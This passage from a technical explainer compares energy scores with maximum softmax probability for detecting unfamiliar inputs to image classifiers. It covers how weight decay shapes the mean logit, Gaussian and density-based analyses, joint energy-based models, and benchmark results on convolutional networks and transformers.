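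Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove a sharper version for training in infinitely small steps without weight decay. If the last layer receives m features, its weights have exactly m independent conserved quantities, which are the sums over classes of the weights attached to each feature. This remains true when the layer sits on top of a deep residual network, if we count only quantities that depend on the last layer alone. Finite steps usually make a conserved quantity drift, and the paper bounds the drift using the quantity's second derivatives. The second derivatives of a sum of weights are zero, so the bound is zero, which agrees with the argument from gradients.

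The average vector w̄ doesn't affect the rest of training either. The gradient that reaches the features is Σ_k p_k w_k − w_y, which doesn't change when the same vector is added to every w_k. Two networks that start with different values of w̄ but are otherwise identical will go through the same training, make the same predictions and end with different energy scores. Under plain gradient descent, w̄ keeps its random initial value. If the initial weights were independent with mean zero, each entry of w̄ is typically about a third of the size of an ordinary weight when there are ten classes, and about a thirtieth when there are a thousand.

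Most training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The loss gradients contribute nothing to w̄, so only weight decay changes it. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, w̄ after n steps is (1 − ηλ)^n times its initial value, whatever the training data. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) analyses the general case of directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss. Along these directions, only weight decay pulls the weights back toward zero, and without it their components stay fixed at a finite value.

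Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, tested the prediction by training a VGG-16 image classifier on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, for 100 epochs (passes through the data). They tracked the sum of the last layer's weights over the classes. The sums followed smooth exponential curves that fell faster with stronger weight decay and matched the theory almost perfectly. With momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, the curves were similar at the usual settings but oscillated when momentum was very high. *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also tracked such a sum and found a gap between actual gradient descent and the theory, which assumes infinitely small steps. Correcting for step size reduced the gap.

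How much w̄ shrinks depends on the learning rate, the decay strength and the number of steps. Kunin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images, which comes to about 39,000 steps over 100 epochs. If the learning rate stayed constant, a decay strength of 0.005 would leave about three billionths of the initial w̄, and a decay strength of 0.0001 would leave 68%. With the weaker decay, the energy score would keep a contribution from the initial w̄, which the training data never adjusted, although the features that multiply it do depend on the data.

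Once w̄ is close to zero, the mean logit is b̄ for every input. The energy score is then

S(x) = b̄ − (1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x)

so it is a function of the softmax output alone. The inputs A and B from the first section, with logits of 5, 2, 1 and 2, −1, −2, could not both come from such a network. If b̄ is zero, both would have logits of 2.33, −0.67 and −1.67 and an energy score of 2.40. The energy score could still rank inputs differently from the MSP, as it did with E and F, and it could still rank them better. But it would contain no information about density that the softmax output lacks.

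This conclusion about energy scores is a derivation. Kunin and colleagues measured the weights, whereas a direct test would compare the mean logits of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The derivation also applies only to losses computed from the softmax output, which leave the mean logit free. Energy-margin fine-tuning adds a loss term that depends on the mean logit, so it can make use of that freedom.

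### Adaptive optimisers and shared weights

The argument that w̄ does not change relies on steps proportional to the gradient. The Adam optimiser divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. These divisors can differ between classes, so the steps may not sum to zero across classes, and w̄ can change.

An extreme version of Adam keeps only the sign of each gradient. For the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with the first class correct, the gradients on the logits are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to zero, but their signs sum to 1. With K classes, a sign step on the class weights for a single example raises the correct logit and lowers the other K − 1 by the same amount. Writing H for the sum of the absolute values of the features, the mean logit falls by ηH(K − 2)/K, and the energy score changes by approximately

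ΔS = η H (2p_y − 1)

With a sign step, the energy score falls whenever the correct class has a probability below one half, even if the classifier ranks it first. For example, if three classes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 and the first is correct, a plain gradient step raises the energy score but a sign step lowers it. Adam itself averages gradients over batches and past steps, so it can raise or lower the mean logit.

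Marcotte and colleagues studied the same sign-only simplification in two-layer linear networks. Their numerical checks found no conserved quantities except when each layer had only one weight. So in a classifier trained with Adam, the mean logit can come to depend on the training data, but the loss does not push it towards the density of that data. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026), which trains on the mixed logits of a weaker and a stronger model, shows that the loss has no curvature in the direction that shifts all logits equally. It uses this to explain how such shifts can appear during training.

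Language models, whose classes are the entries of the vocabulary, add another complication. Many of them use the same table of weights to read words in and to score candidate next words, which is called weight tying. The table therefore also receives gradients as the input layer, and these need not sum to zero over the vocabulary.

There is indirect evidence that w̄ is not zero in several language models. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, compress a model's output layer by rounding its weights to four bits. Before rounding, they subtract a multiple t of w̄ from every class's weights, which leaves the unrounded predictions unchanged but alters the rounding errors. If w̄ were zero, the subtraction would do nothing. They measured how far the rounded model's predictions diverge from the original's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,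 where 0 means identical predictions:

| Model | No subtraction | w̄ subtracted once (t = 1) | Best multiple found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (tied weights) | 1.23 | 0.81 | 0.35 (t = 4) |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 1.12 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| XGLM-1.7B | 2.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 (t = 1) |

These figures come from the simplest of the three rounding methods tested. They show that w̄ is large enough to affect rounding, but not how much the mean logit varies between inputs.

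The method also changes the energy score, although before rounding it leaves the probability of every next word unchanged. Subtracting 4w̄ from every class's weights in Phi-4-mini changes their average from w̄ to −3w̄, so the part of the mean logit that varies with the input changes sign and triples in size. If that part had helped to rank familiar text above unfamiliar text, it would now have the opposite effect, three times as strongly.

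## How closely does the energy track a real density, and would a real density be enough?

The energy score differs from the log density even when the features of each class are Gaussian, the case that suits it best. The difference grows with distance from the centre of the classes, so the score can rank very rare inputs as the most familiar. Researchers have trained classifiers whose energy fits a density, but on images those densities detected unfamiliar inputs less well than softmax probability did. Even an exact density would not be enough, because it measures how common an input is in the training data, whereas detection depends on whether the input is more likely to have come from somewhere else.

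### The best case: Gaussian features

Let h be the vector of features that a classifier's last layer receives. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, examined what happens if the features of each class k follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ_k and a covariance Σ that all classes share. If class k makes up a share π_k of the data, the log density of h together with class k is

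log p(h, k) = −½(h − μ_k)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ_k) + log π_k − c

where c is a constant. Multiplying out the square gives

log p(h, k) = w_k · h + b_k − ½hᵀΣ⁻¹h − c

with w_k = Σ⁻¹μ_k and b_k = log π_k − ½μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k. The first two terms are exactly what a linear last layer computes. The quadratic term is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it. A classifier with the logits w_k · h + b_k therefore gives the correct class probabilities, and cross-entropy has nothing left to improve. But the energy score of those logits is

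S = log p(h) + ½hᵀΣ⁻¹h + c

so it exceeds the log density by a term that grows with the square of the distance from the origin.

Suppose there is a single feature, with two equally common classes centred at 2 and −2, each with a variance of 1.

| Feature value h | MSP | Energy score | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −2.0 | −2.9 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 1.3 | −1.6 |
| 4 | above 0.9999 | 5.3 | −3.6 |
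| 10 | above 0.9999 | 17.3 | −33.6 |

The energy score and the density both rise as the feature value goes from 0 to 2, the class centre. Beyond that, the density falls but the energy score keeps rising. A feature value of 10 lies eight standard deviations from the nearest class, yet it has by far the highest energy score in the table.

Morteza and Li use this mixture to show that the MSP misranks inputs beyond ±4 and near 0. The energy score misranks the same inputs because it ranks inputs exactly as the MSP does in a two-class classifier whose logits have a constant sum.

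The extra term depends on the average of the class weight vectors, which the predictions do not fix, so it need not measure distance from the origin. If weight decay has shrunk that average to zero, the same algebra gives an extra term of ½(h − μ̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ̄), up to a constant, where μ̄ is the average of the class means. The energy score then detects unfamiliar inputs well when their features fall between the classes, but poorly when their features lie further out than the classes.

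Morteza and Li restore the missing term. They estimate the class means μ_k and the shared covariance Σ from the training features, replace each logit with −½(h − μ_k)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ_k), and take the log-sum-exp as before. If the features are Gaussian and the classes equally common, the result is the log density plus a constant. They call this score GEM, for Gaussian mixture based energy measurement, and compare it with an older detector, the Mahalanobis score, which uses only the scaled distance to the nearest class mean. The figures are averages over six sets of unfamiliar images.

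| Training data and measure | MSP | Energy score | Mahalanobis | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FPR95 | 51.0% | 33.0% | 37.0% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 90.9% | 91.9% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100, FPR95 | 80.4% | 73.6% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 75.5% | 79.6% | 82.7% | 82.7% |

The correction helped a great deal on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it improved AUROC but let through more unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold than the plain energy score. GEM and the Mahalanobis score are almost indistinguishable, which is expected because a log-sum-exp exceeds the largest of its K terms by at most log K. The gain on CIFAR-100 therefore comes from measuring distance to the class means, and GEM's exact match to the density added nothing measurable over the Mahalanobis score.

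### Far from the training data

Real features need not be Gaussian, but ReLU networks produce a similar error for a different reason. When we multiply an input x by an ever larger factor α, each logit of such a network eventually becomes a straight line in α:

f_k(αx) = α·s_k + a_k

Hein and colleagues proved that the MSP then tends to 1. Their theorem does not cover the energy score, but it follows from the same formula that, for large α, the score is approximately α times the largest slope s_k, plus a constant.

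The outcome depends on the sign of that slope. With slopes of −1, −2 and −4, the first class's lead keeps growing and the MSP tends to 1, but the energy score falls without limit, so the system correctly abstains. With slopes of 2, −1 and −1, the energy score rises without limit, so the input eventually scores as more familiar than anything in the training data.

If a network's mean logit is the same for every input, the slopes of its logits along any ray away from the data must average to zero. The largest slope is then positive unless all the slopes are equal, which Hein and colleagues' condition on the network rules out for almost every x. The energy score therefore indicates high density far from the data. Weight decay pushes networks towards a constant mean logit, which makes this failure more reliable.

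GEM avoids the problem as long as the features keep growing with α, because it subtracts the squared distance, which eventually outweighs any linear growth. Changing the architecture can also help. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs close to stored points, give nearly uniform class probabilities far from the data. All their logits shrink to zero there, so the energy score approaches log K instead of growing.

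For images, whose pixel values are bounded, these limits describe only the direction in which the scores drift, not the values that they reach.

### Training a classifier to fit a density

If cross-entropy leaves the density of the inputs free, an obvious response is to add a second objective that fits it. Grathwohl and colleagues did this in 2019 and called the result a joint energy-based model. Their training procedure repeats four steps:

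1. Compute the cross-entropy loss on a batch of labelled images.
2. Pick starting images from a store of 10,000 previously generated ones or, 5% of the time, start from random noise.
3. Change each starting image in 20 steps. Each step moves the pixels in the direction that raises the energy score and adds a little random noise.
4. Update the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, raise the energy score of the real images and lower that of the generated ones. Then put the generated images in the store.

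The generated images replace the calculation of the normaliser Z. They show where the network currently places high density, and the fourth step lowers the score there. Once the generated images resemble the real ones, the increases and decreases in the score roughly cancel.

The fit is only approximate. The sampling method in the third step, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, draws correctly from the model's density only if the step size determines the amount of noise and shrinks over time. Grathwohl and colleagues used far less noise than this requires because the correct amount overwhelmed the gradient. Each sampling step also takes about as much computation as an ordinary training iteration.

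Training was also unstable. Occasionally the store supplied an image with unusually high free energy. Its gradients were orders of magnitude larger than those of other images, and the model diverged. Grathwohl and colleagues tried clipping the gradients and ignoring such images, but neither worked. Only a lower learning rate or more sampling steps helped consistently, and both slowed training. The finished model classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.8% for an ordinary network of the same type. Most of that gap came from leaving out batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations. That change alone raised the error from 4.2% to 6.4%. Stability was still a research problem in 2023, when Sustek and colleagues published work on it.

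The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. Glow is a generative model, a network that learns to produce new data that resembles its training data, and it can compute the density it assigns to any image.

| Model and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, log density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Joint model, log density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Joint model, MSP | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
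| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy score | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The first four rows are Grathwohl and colleagues' results. The last comes from Liu and colleagues, who used a different network and compared it with the joint model but not with the ordinary classifier's MSP. Their own classifier's MSP reached 0.92 on house numbers, slightly above its energy score, so energy did not beat softmax on that test.

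Joint training improved the MSP on celebrity faces from 0.62 to 0.79, which suggests that fitting a density can help a classifier even when the density is the weaker detector.

The log density that the joint model assigned to its generated images clustered by class, with cars highest, and the 100 images with the highest density were all cars. Within a class, high-density images tended to have a centred object on a white background, and low-density ones a colourful background such as a forest. An unfamiliar object on a plain background could therefore get a high density.

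### High density without familiarity

The joint model's weak results might come from its rough approximation of the density. That cannot explain Glow's far worse results, because Glow computes its density exactly. Glow's AUROC on house numbers was 0.05, so it gave a randomly chosen house-number image a higher density than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image about 95% of the time, although it had trained only on CIFAR-10.

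Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues drew attention to this reversal in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They concluded that likelihoods, the densities a model assigns to data, cannot alone identify the training set or inputs like it. They showed that the reversal would persist for any parameter values in a variant of Glow that stretches space by the same factor everywhere. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics rather than what the images depict. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the problem is particularly common when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data, such as images of house numbers given to a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles.

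One explanation is that, in many dimensions, the points of highest density can be points that almost never occur. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If we draw that many independent numbers from a standard Gaussian, the point almost always lies about 55 units from the origin, the square root of 3,072. Density is highest at the origin, where the log density is about 1,536 above that of a typical draw. But draws almost never land near the origin, because probability depends on density multiplied by volume, and there is very little volume there.

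*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) proposed a test based on this idea. The test flags inputs whose likelihoods are too high or too low to be typical of the training data. It succeeded in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

Grathwohl and colleagues tried a related score, which penalises inputs where the log density changes steeply. It raised the joint model's AUROC on house numbers from 0.67 to 0.83. With Glow the score was erratic, with an AUROC of 0.95 on house numbers but 0.27 on blends of CIFAR-10 images.

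Typicality also depends on what we choose to measure. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the high-dimensional Gaussian in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The origin is highly atypical if we measure each point's distance from the origin, but perfectly typical if we measure the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly every draw. We can't tell from the data alone which measure matters.

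Density has a similar dependence on how we describe the input, even if the model is perfect. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) examines what happens when we re-express the same data in different coordinates. Suppose a positive measurement has a density of 0.3 at the value 1 and 0.1 at the value 5, so 1 looks more familiar. If we record the logarithm instead, each density is multiplied by the original value, because the logarithm squeezes large values together. The densities become 0.3 and 0.5, so 5 now looks more familiar, even though the objects and how often they occur haven't changed. Image files make a similar change when they store brightness on a non-linear scale.

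Le Lan and Dinh conclude that detecting anomalies by likelihood relies on strong assumptions that its users seldom state. The claim that energy follows "the" density also relies on an unstated assumption, because a photograph's density depends on the coordinate system. Changing coordinates can change which of two photographs has the higher density, so a single energy score cannot rank photographs correctly in every coordinate system.

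### Common inputs and inputs from elsewhere

Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that ranking images by their true density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates the training data from uniform noise. Uniform noise has a density of 1 for every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. The ideal classifier's output is therefore p(x)/(p(x) + λ), where p(x) is the density of the training data and λ is a positive constant that depends on how much noise is mixed with that data. This fraction increases with p(x), so the classifier and the density put images in the same order.

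We wouldn't expect a network that has learned to tell photographs from random noise to recognise when a photograph shows a new kind of animal. Grathwohl and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Glow and the joint model both separated CIFAR-10 from uniform noise perfectly (AUROC 1.0), but their AUROCs fell to 0.05 and 0.67, respectively, on house numbers. Energy-margin fine-tuning replaces the noise with a chosen set of auxiliary outliers, which changes what the score estimates.

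Li and colleagues make the same point with Bayes' rule. A detector should estimate the probability that an input is OOD, which increases with the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x). The density p(x) is only the denominator of this ratio. Unlike the density, the ratio stays the same under a change of coordinates, which multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

Their simplest example has familiar inputs from a Gaussian centred at 0 and unfamiliar inputs from one centred at 2, both with variance 1. The true density of the familiar inputs is the same at −2 and 2, although an unfamiliar input is far more likely to be near 2. Ranking by density gives an AUROC of 0.86, while ranking by how far left an input lies gives 0.92. A Gaussian model of the familiar inputs approaches the better ranking only as its centre moves towards minus infinity, which makes its fit to those inputs arbitrarily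 bad.

For example, a training set might contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A density that captures the breeds accurately will make every dog look a hundred times less familiar than every cat, which is useless for detecting birds or lorries.

Li and colleagues tested the conflict on features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. They fitted one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance, as the Mahalanobis score does, then gradually moved the covariance from its best estimate towards the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together. The model's fit to held-out images from the training classes got progressively worse, but its detection of images from other ImageNet classes improved at every stage. Because only the covariance changed, this is strong evidence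 against treating a better density as a better detector.

More powerful generative models did not remove the difficulty. Among normalising flows of various sizes, the family that includes Glow, those that fitted celebrity faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues also tested a diffusion transformer, a much newer kind of image generator, and scored each image by how well the model removed noise they had added to it. Trained on ImageNet-1K, the model detected wildlife photographs from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on surface textures, which it often reconstructed accurately despite never having trained on them.

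The ratio also puts the Gaussian example in a different light. The term that the energy score omits, −½hᵀΣ⁻¹h − c, is itself the log density of a Gaussian centred at the origin with covariance Σ. So under the Gaussian assumption

S = log p(h) − log q(h)

where q is that second Gaussian. The energy score is then the best possible score for telling the training data from unfamiliar inputs distributed like q, and in that case it beats the true density. With the two classes at ±2 and unfamiliar inputs from a standard Gaussian centred at 0, the energy score has an AUROC of 0.86 and the exact density has 0.72. If the unfamiliar inputs cluster around 10 instead, the energy score's AUROC is almost 0 and the density's is almost 1.

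Morteza and Li's simulations happen to use the arrangement that favours plain energy, with unfamiliar inputs placed around the origin. Morteza and Li gave GEM the true class means to avoid fitting errors. GEM accepted more unfamiliar inputs as the number of features rose from 100 to 1,000 and as the number of classes rose from 10 to 100. They attribute the first trend to the tendency of high-dimensional Gaussian points to lie far from their centre.

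By the algebra, the plain energy score should give a different result. With the class means 10 units from the origin, as in their test of dimension, an unfamiliar input would pass the 95% threshold only if one of K standard Gaussian draws exceeded about 8.4, which practically never happens, regardless of the number of features. GEM adds up random variation from every feature, including those that carry no information about the classes, whereas this variation cancels in the ratio.

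This advantage holds only if unfamiliar features gather around the centre of the classes with the same spread, which depends on the network and the unfamiliar data.

### Density in a learned feature space

Much of the case against density-based detection concerns densities over pixels and may not apply to densities over features. A network trained to classify discards much of the detail that misled Glow, such as smooth backgrounds. Li and colleagues partly agree, arguing that a useful density would describe a coarse summary of the input that keeps the attributes separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs and ideally nothing more. In the example of the breeds, that density would be the frequency of dogs and cats. A feature density can also help in practice, since GEM, which uses one, has an FPR95 16.6 points lower than the energy score on CIFAR-100.

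A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and these may not be the ones that distinguish a new class. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, since the network had never needed to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The same overlap would have limited an exact density over these features.

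Even when the features contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, a density gives weight to all of them, relevant or not. Li and colleagues reduced the features of several ImageNet classifiers to a few main directions, choosing how many to keep by looking at the unfamiliar images. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the choice did not carry over from one set of unfamiliar images to another. With one vision transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for new ImageNet classes worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs. A developer who does not know what unfamiliar inputs will look like cannot make this choice in advance.

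Larger networks learn richer features, which slowly narrows the gap. Li and colleagues estimated the best achievable result by training a linear classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features. Even with features from the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale image data, the classifier's AUROC on the new ImageNet classes was more than 5 points short of perfect. A non-linear detector might do better, so this is only a rough limit. The existing detectors, including the energy and Mahalanobis scores, did worse than the linear classifier.

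## When does the energy score detect unfamiliar inputs better than softmax probability?

The energy score usually detects unfamiliar inputs better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on convolutional image classifiers, but it often does worse on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The size of the gain also depends on the test images and on whether we measure FPR95 or AUROC. The largest logit is the safest choice of the three scores, because it sometimes ranks first and never ranks last in the published comparisons that include all of them.

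### The original test on CIFAR images

Liu and colleagues trained one WideResNet, a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100. They tested each on six sets of unfamiliar images. Places365, LSUN and iSUN contain photographs of scenes, and LSUN appears twice, once cropped to the size of a CIFAR image and once shrunk to it. Each cell below gives the percentage for MSP, then for the energy score.

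| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.3 → 52.8 | 88.5 → 85.2 | 83.3 → 79.4 | 73.3 → 76.3 |
| House numbers | 48.5 → 35.6 | 91.9 → 91.0 | 84.6 → 85.8 | 71.4 → 74.0 |
| Places365 | 59.5 → 40.1 | 88.2 → 89.9 | 82.8 → 80.6 | 73.8 → 75.4 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.8 → 8.3 | 95.7 → 98.4 | 66.5 → 35.3 | 83.8 → 93.5 |
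| LSUN, shrunk | 52.2 → 27.6 | 91.4 → 94.2 | 82.4 → 79.5 | 75.4 → 79.2 |
| iSUN | 56.0 → 33.7 | 89.8 → 92.6 | 82.8 → 81.0 | 75.5 → 78.9 |
| Average | 51.0 → 33.0 | 90.9 → 91.9 | 80.4 → 73.6 | 75.5 → 79.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the energy score improved FPR95 on all six sets but AUROC on only four. On CIFAR-100, the 6.8-point improvement in average FPR95 comes mostly from the cropped LSUN images. Without them, the average falls only from 83.2% to 81.3%, so the detector still accepts about four out of five unfamiliar images. The AUROC gain on CIFAR-100 is spread more broadly across the sets, and is 2.9 points without the cropped images.

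Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier on house numbers and tested it on the other collections as unfamiliar inputs, including CIFAR-10. The energy score improved both measures on every set and reduced the average FPR95 from 22.5% to 13.8%.

The ODIN detector, which raises the softmax temperature and slightly alters each image before scoring it, did nearly as well as energy in the same test. Its average FPR95 was 35.7% on CIFAR-10 and 74.6% on CIFAR-100. ODIN uses softmax probabilities, yet it achieved 15 of the 18 points that energy gained on CIFAR-10, so most of that gain did not require the mean logit. The energy score's practical advantage was that it had no settings to tune.

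### Why FPR95 and AUROC can disagree

FPR95 uses one threshold, whereas AUROC summarises all of them. If we average the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted over every share of familiar inputs accepted, from 0% to 100%, we get 1 − AUROC. Thresholds that accept more than 95% of familiar inputs can therefore change the AUROC by at most 5 percentage points.

Suppose we test two scores on 100 familiar and 10 unfamiliar images. The first score places six unfamiliar images just above the six lowest familiar ones, and the other four below all the familiar ones. Its FPR95 is 60%, but its AUROC is 0.964 because those six images each outrank only six familiar ones. The second score places two unfamiliar images above all the familiar ones and the other eight below them. Its FPR95 is only 20%, but its AUROC is also lower, at 0.80.

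Liu and colleagues' texture result has the same pattern. The energy score accepted fewer textures than MSP at the 95% threshold, but averaged over all thresholds, energy accepted 14.8% of them and MSP 11.5%. Energy must therefore have accepted more textures than MSP at some of the stricter thresholds, so some textures outscored a large share of the CIFAR-10 images. This could happen if the features of those textures lay further out than the classes, where the energy score keeps rising, but Liu and colleagues did not report how large the features were.

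### Convolutional networks and transformers

Later comparisons cover classifiers with many more classes and newer architectures. *TriScore* includes results for two convolutional ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and RegNet, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The near-OOD images come from SSB-Hard and NINCO. The far-OOD images are wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, textures, and the varied OpenImage-O collection. The table gives the average AUROC for each group, in percent.

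| Network | Unfamiliar images | MSP | Max-logit score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Near-OOD | 76.0 | 76.5 | 75.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Far-OOD | 85.2 | 89.6 | 89.5 |
| RegNet | Near-OOD | 82.6 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| RegNet | Far-OOD | 91.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Near-OOD | 73.5 | 68.3 | 62.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Far-OOD | 86.0 | 83.5 | 79.0 |
| Swin-T | Near-OOD | 76.8 | 75.7 | 73.2 |
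| Swin-T | Far-OOD | 86.3 | 84.8 | 81.3 |

On ResNet-50, the energy score beats MSP by 4 points on far-OOD images but does no better on near-OOD images. On RegNet it beats MSP on both, by slightly more on near-OOD images. On the two transformers it does worse than MSP on both, by 11 points on near-OOD images for ViT-B/16. So how far the unfamiliar images are from the training classes does not determine which score detects them better, although it strongly affects how well any of the scores works.

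The energy score sometimes detects near-OOD inputs better than far-OOD ones. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) report its AUROC for each test set on two networks. On Swin-B, a larger relative of Swin-T, it was 79.1% on SSB-Hard, a near-OOD set, and 77.0% on photographs of places, a far-OOD set. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it was 79.2% on CIFAR-10 and 73.1% on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training images.

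Their main comparison averages results over eight sets of unfamiliar images for each of five classifiers. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the FPR95, in percent.

| Classifier | MSP | Max-logit score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.2 / 79.2 | 80.2 / 77.6 | 80.3 / 76.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.4 / 83.7 | 77.2 / 82.3 | 77.2 / 81.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 78.8 / 72.5 | 82.2 / 67.1 | 82.0 / 67.7 |
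| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.9 / 68.2 | 80.4 / 61.0 | 79.3 / 60.7 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 85.0 / 51.6 | 85.2 / 44.8 | 84.0 / 44.8 |

The two tables together cover nine classifiers. The energy score had a higher average AUROC than MSP on all five convolutional networks, by 2 to 5 points, and a lower one on all four transformers, by 0.6 to 9 points.

Architecture explains only part of the difference. On ViT-B/16, MSP had almost the same average AUROC in both papers (79.8% in TriScore and 79.9% in Yang and colleagues' table), whereas the energy score had 70.7% in one and 79.3% in the other. The papers used different test sets and may have used different trained copies of the network. If so, the energy score is more sensitive than MSP to how the network was trained. Shijo and colleagues found another exception on ResNet-50d, a convolutional network, where the energy score's FPR95 was 8 points worse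 than MSP's.

The choice of measure also matters a lot for the transformers. On ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, Yang and colleagues found that the energy score had a slightly lower AUROC than MSP but an FPR95 about 7 points better. TriScore's FPR95 follows the other convention and counts familiar images wrongly flagged as unfamiliar. By that measure, energy did far worse than MSP on ViT-B/16 (89.3% against 66.8%) and Swin-T (79.5% against 60.1%).

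The usual convention sets the threshold among the lowest-scoring familiar images, while TriScore's sets it among the highest-scoring unfamiliar ones. The two results are compatible if energy handles the first group well and the second badly, as it did with the textures in Liu and colleagues' test. They don't prove that it does, because they come from different networks. The usual convention matches the situation of a developer who sets the threshold using only familiar data.

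### Few classes do not guarantee a gain

Energy's largest improvement in FPR95 came on the ten-class CIFAR-10 network, but having few classes does not guarantee an improvement. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 to sort photographs of apple leaves into five categories, four for diseases and one for healthy leaves. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which weights the five categories equally, was 93.4%. The paper then tested the classifier on images of cars, textures and flowers.

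| Unfamiliar images | MSP, AUROC | Energy score, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.482 | 0.516 |
| Textures | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Flowers | 0.415 | 0.404 |

Both scores performed at about chance on cars and worse than chance on flowers, so the network typically gave flowers a higher MSP and energy score than apple leaves. The FPR95 was above 94% in every case. A classifier that only has to tell leaf diseases apart may never learn features that distinguish cars from leaves, even though the two look nothing alike.

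Another experiment in the same study replaced the softmax with five independent yes-or-no outputs, each trained with its own binary loss. Without any OOD images in training, AUROC rose to 0.751 on cars, 0.844 on textures and 0.794 on flowers. Each image's score was its largest output probability. In this kind of network, each probability increases with its logit, so this score ranks images in the same order as the max-logit score.

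Adding the same constant to every logit leaves softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes independent yes-or-no outputs. Adding 5 to all five logits raises every "yes" probability, which increases the loss for the four wrong classes. Training with independent outputs therefore makes the absolute size of a logit meaningful. The improvement fits this explanation, but the study did not measure the logits directly and used only one data set.

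### What each score rewards

MSP works because many unfamiliar inputs produce weaker versions of the logits that familiar inputs produce. If the mean logit is zero and we multiply every logit by a number between 0 and 1, the largest logit's lead shrinks, so the MSP falls. The energy score also falls, because its derivative with respect to the multiplier, Σ_k p_k f_k, is positive. This sum is an average that gives more weight to larger logits, so it exceeds their plain average of zero. All three scores detect this kind of unfamiliar input, and they can disagree only when the pattern of the logits changes as well.

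The next table gives two constructed examples in which the scores disagree. The mean logit is zero for all four inputs, so the differences do not come from information that softmax discards.

| Classifier | Input | Logits | MSP | Max-logit score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | Familiar, ambiguous | 9, 8.5, and eight at −2.19 | 0.62 | 9 | 9.47 |
| 10 classes | Unfamiliar | 5, and nine at −0.56 | 0.97 | 5 | 5.03 |
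| 1,000 classes | Familiar | 8, and 999 at −0.01 | 0.75 | 8 | 8.29 |
| 1,000 classes | Unfamiliar | 7.5, fifty at 4.5, and 949 at −0.24 | 0.26 | 7.5 | 8.86 |

In the ten-class example, the familiar image strongly resembles two classes, such as a cat that could be a dog. Its MSP drops to 0.62 because the two classes share the probability. The unfamiliar image's largest logit is much smaller, but no other class comes close to it, so MSP ranks this image as more familiar. Energy ranks the two images correctly because higher logits make an image score as more familiar, and ambiguity between classes hardly lowers that score.

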